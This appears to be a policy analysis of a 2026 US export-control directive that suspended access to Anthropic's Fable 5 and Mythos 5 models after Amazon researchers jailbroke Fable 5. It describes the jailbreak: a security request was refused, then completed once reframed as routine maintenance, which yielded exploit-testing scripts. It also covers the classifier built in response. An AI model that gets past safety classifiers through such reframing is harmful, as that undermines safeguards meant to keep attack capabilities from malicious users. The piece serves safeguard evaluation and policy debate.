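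The legal basis for the controls was doubtful. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence the general rules don't require. Mayer Brown found no precedent for treating access to a hosted model as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely was not an export if the user didn't receive the technology or source code behind it. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department lacked that power. An essay published by the Harvard Law Review called the question unsettled. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive.

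### What Amazon's researchers found

Amazon has not published its researchers' paper. Most of what is known about it comes from Anthropic and from Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security, whom Anthropic asked for an opinion. Moussouris created Microsoft's first bug bounty and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, so she is well qualified to judge the paper. She said that Anthropic was not paying her, according to an Atlantic article quoted by Willison (2026). But Anthropic chose her, and she campaigned against the controls.

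Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* reports that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a direct request to look for security problems, but complied when the researchers presented the work as ordinary maintenance. They then turned its output, in several manual steps, into scripts that test whether a patch works.

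Anthropic gave a similar but slightly less benign summary, saying that Fable identified a number of vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The two accounts may describe the same thing, because a script that tests a patch has to try to trigger the flaw.

According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, administration officials made a much stronger claim, that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. Some press reports also described previously unknown flaws and working exploits. Moussouris's description of the Amazon paper contradicts both accounts. The other five companies might have found something worse, but Anthropic said on 12 June that it understood the government to have received only one potential jailbreak.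 The terms of Fable's return also count against the officials' claim, since officials would probably have demanded more than the changes Anthropic made if they had held proof that anyone could turn Fable into Mythos.

People reported other jailbreaks of Fable 5 in June besides Amazon's. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic disputed the importance of the ones it had seen, saying they produced either harmless answers or minor findings available without Mythos.

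### Anthropic's replication

Anthropic tested whether weaker models could do what Fable had done for Amazon's researchers. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could all identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic tried on the exploit demonstration could produce it: its own Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, along with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7.

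Haiku is Anthropic's small, cheap model, so the demonstration was probably very simple. The result for Kimi is also relevant to the directive, because an American export rule can't stop a Chinese company from serving its customers. Anthropic had said on 12 June that other public models could find the flaws without any bypass. An attacker who wanted those particular results would have had no reason to try to bypass Fable's safeguards.

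Weaker public models could produce everything in the paper, so the jailbreak's capability gain is 0. Under the zero-gain rule in the severity scale that Anthropic published in July, it rates CJS-0, the lowest rating. The rule did not exist in June, and Anthropic drafted it with partners, including Amazon, after the suspension had shown how much the company needed one.

The zero is also less informative than it looks because the tasks were easy. Amazon's researchers used known flaws and planted ones, and every model Anthropic tried could handle the exploit demonstration. Fable could not do better than the weaker models on such tasks, whether the jailbreak unlocked all of Mythos's capabilities or almost none. The replication therefore shows that the outputs were harmless, but it does not show that the jailbreak method was harmless.

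A harder task would distinguish the two. On Anthropic's Firefox test, Mythos 5 wrote ten times as many full exploits as Opus 4.8. Testers could give that task to the June version of Fable, using the same approach Amazon's researchers used for their own task. If the classifiers still blocked nearly every attempt, the jailbreak would be narrow and the score of zero would be fair. If Fable came anywhere near Mythos 5's success rate, the jailbreak would deserve one of the highest scores for capability gain.

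The first outcome seems much more likely. A request to build a working exploit is hard to present as maintenance, and the classifiers could still stop the answer once it began to include an exploit. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos. It may have run tests of this kind, but it has published only the comparison on Amazon's own tasks.

### The new classifier and its cost

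Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's paper. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases and sends those requests to Opus 4.8. In the rest, it says, Fable may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The company's figure covers only one technique, so it is weak evidence of how the classifier would handle a variation.

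Moussouris had written in June that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, because the requests that worked were defensive, and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. The new classifier did block this technique, contrary to her first prediction, but Anthropic acknowledged that it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, as her second prediction implied.

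Mercor, an outside company, measured part of that effect. Its *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that the returned model scored 54.8% on Mercor's software engineering benchmark, roughly 10 points lower than in June. Opus 4.8, a cheaper model, scored 45.3%, so Fable's lead over it had fallen by about half, from about 20 points to 9.5. Scores on other professional work barely changed.

If Anthropic's replication is right, this added very little security, because attackers could already get the same help from Haiku. Programmers also lost some of Fable's help. The change presumably benefited Anthropic by helping to get Fable back on sale.

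Anthropic's later policy also suggests that it never considered the behaviour dangerous. Since version 5.1, any paying customer has been able to get something very similar to what Amazon's researchers needed a bypass to get in June. Other public models had improved in the meantime, which would justify some loosening under Anthropic's rules, but weaker models could already find the flaws described in Amazon's paper when the government intervened.

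### How the controls ended

Lutnick announced the withdrawal on 30 June, citing an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models, meaning the risk that they would reach the wrong users. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

Part of the answer may be what Anthropic promised. In a letter seen by Reuters, Lutnick connected the decision to the company's agreement to look for security risks proactively and cooperate with the government, as DW reported. Anthropic's own list of commitments is more specific:

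- For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it will give government testers expanded early access to the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help them.
- It will notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the new safeguards it builds in response so that others can test them.
- It will set up teams for joint research with the government and provide computing power for government tests.
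- It will work towards a voluntary security and evaluation standard for the whole industry.

Early access to the safeguards is probably the most useful of these. If government testers attack the classifiers before a release, then when someone reports a bypass, officials will already have some idea of what a typical one gives an attacker. Anthropic says it worked with the US government on testing Fable's safeguards before launch, so the government already knew something about them in June. But those tests, whatever they showed, did not prevent the directive three days after launch.

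CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, examined both the original safeguards and the new ones. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agree that the safeguards are "extraordinarily strong", but CAISI does not seem to have published this judgement or the tests behind it. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the government's own specialists thought highly of safeguards whose failure had alarmed other officials.

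Amazon's public position is also favourable. On 30 June Amy Herzog, head of security at Amazon's cloud division, wrote in AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that Amazon's testers had worked with Anthropic to improve Fable's protections, and that the model now offered its reasoning skills "without giving adversaries significant new security capabilities". She was describing the new safeguards and didn't say how serious the original bypass had been. Amazon was about to resume selling Fable, so it had a commercial reason to reassure customers. Its spokesperson declined to discuss the company's conversations with the government.

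The Commerce Department has said less. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, told a House committee that the directive "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". S&P Global (2026) reports that when members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler said such assessments were CAISI's job. He also said the directive had gone through no interagency review and didn't need one. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) contains a June request from a group of House members that the department explain this, because the law sets out an interagency and public notice process for controls on emerging technologies.

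Kessler's testimony is hard, but not impossible, to reconcile with CAISI's reported view. CAISI may have found the underlying model very dangerous and separately judged the safeguards to be strong. An official could accept both findings and still decide that the safeguards weren't enough.

### Was the government right to act?

Officials had some good reasons to worry on 12 June. Fable had refused a request and then done much the same work when the researchers asked differently, which the safeguards were supposed to prevent. Anthropic calls the case borderline, but its classifiers should still have blocked it. Anthropic had also spent two months saying that the underlying model was too dangerous for general release, and nobody in government could yet know whether the bypass would work for more dangerous requests.

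Officials also thought Anthropic was taking the matter too lightly. One source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company was "overly confident" and that the suspension would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. People close to Anthropic deny this. They told Fox Business that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes and never refused to fix anything, but had received no details about the problem.

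Anthropic argued that the bypass exposed nothing unique to Mythos, and that a general standard of recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The second argument assumes that every public model has narrow jailbreaks, which is probably true. AISI had made more worrying progress against Fable 5 before the launch than Amazon's researchers did after it.

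The administration's answer was that it did not intend to apply the standard to everyone. An official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they fell short of the level Mythos had set. On this view, a small bypass matters more when the underlying model is more capable. The government therefore judged Fable by its underlying capability, while Anthropic judged it by the capabilities someone had reached through the bypass. The government's approach makes sense while nobody knows how far a bypass goes, since the underlying capability is then the worst case. Once testers have established the bypass's limits, Anthropic's approach is better, because attackers can do harm only with the capabilities they can reach.

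The invented figures from the decision rule show how much this uncertainty could justify. Safeguarded release had a net benefit of $348 million a year and vetted access alone $248 million. Suppose there is a probability *q* that the new bypass is total, so that all 2,000 attackers get through the public version and the harm from it rises from $50 million to $1,000 million. The expected net benefit of leaving both versions on sale, in millions of dollars a year, is then

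348 − 950*q*

Suspending only the public version is better if this falls below 248, which happens when *q* is above about 10.5%. Someone who had just heard that a competent team got past the safeguards within days might well have put *q* that high. Suspending both versions reduces the benefit to zero. This is better than leaving both on sale only if *q* is above about 37%, and it is never better than suspending the public version alone.

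A short suspension of Fable was defensible given what officials knew that Friday. Taking Mythos 5 away from vetted defenders was unjustified, at least as a response to the bypass, because those customers already had the capabilities that the bypass might have exposed.

The directive also covered Mythos 5, which suggests that officials were worried about more than a flaw in Fable's classifiers. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable was released. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations for Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic had cut off a telecommunications company's access soon after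 the government asked. A dispute over who was on the vetted list would explain an export control on Mythos much better than a flaw in Fable's classifiers would. To that extent, the suspension is weak evidence about how well the safeguards work.

The length of the suspension is also hard to justify by the uncertainty alone. By the evening of 12 June, Anthropic had found that GPT-5.5 could do what the paper showed. Officials did not have to believe the company, but CAISI could have repeated the comparison within days while also trying the bypass on harder targets. Meanwhile, Anthropic could have offered to send all cybersecurity-related requests to Opus 4.8 so that customers could keep using Fable for everything else. It is not known whether either side proposed this.

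### What nobody outside can check

Judging the case independently requires the Amazon paper, or a version with the method removed that still lists the tasks, the number of attempts and the outputs. Publishing that much would help attackers little, given how widely available Anthropic says the results are. CAISI could publish its own comparison of Fable with the weaker models, to replace the test Anthropic ran on its own product. The five other companies could say whether they found the same bypass, found a different one or knew only what Amazon had told them.

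It would also help to know whether anyone else used the technique during the four days Fable was on sale. Anthropic could have searched its 30-day record of traffic, but it has not said whether it did. If nobody ran that search by mid-July, it is probably no longer possible to find out.
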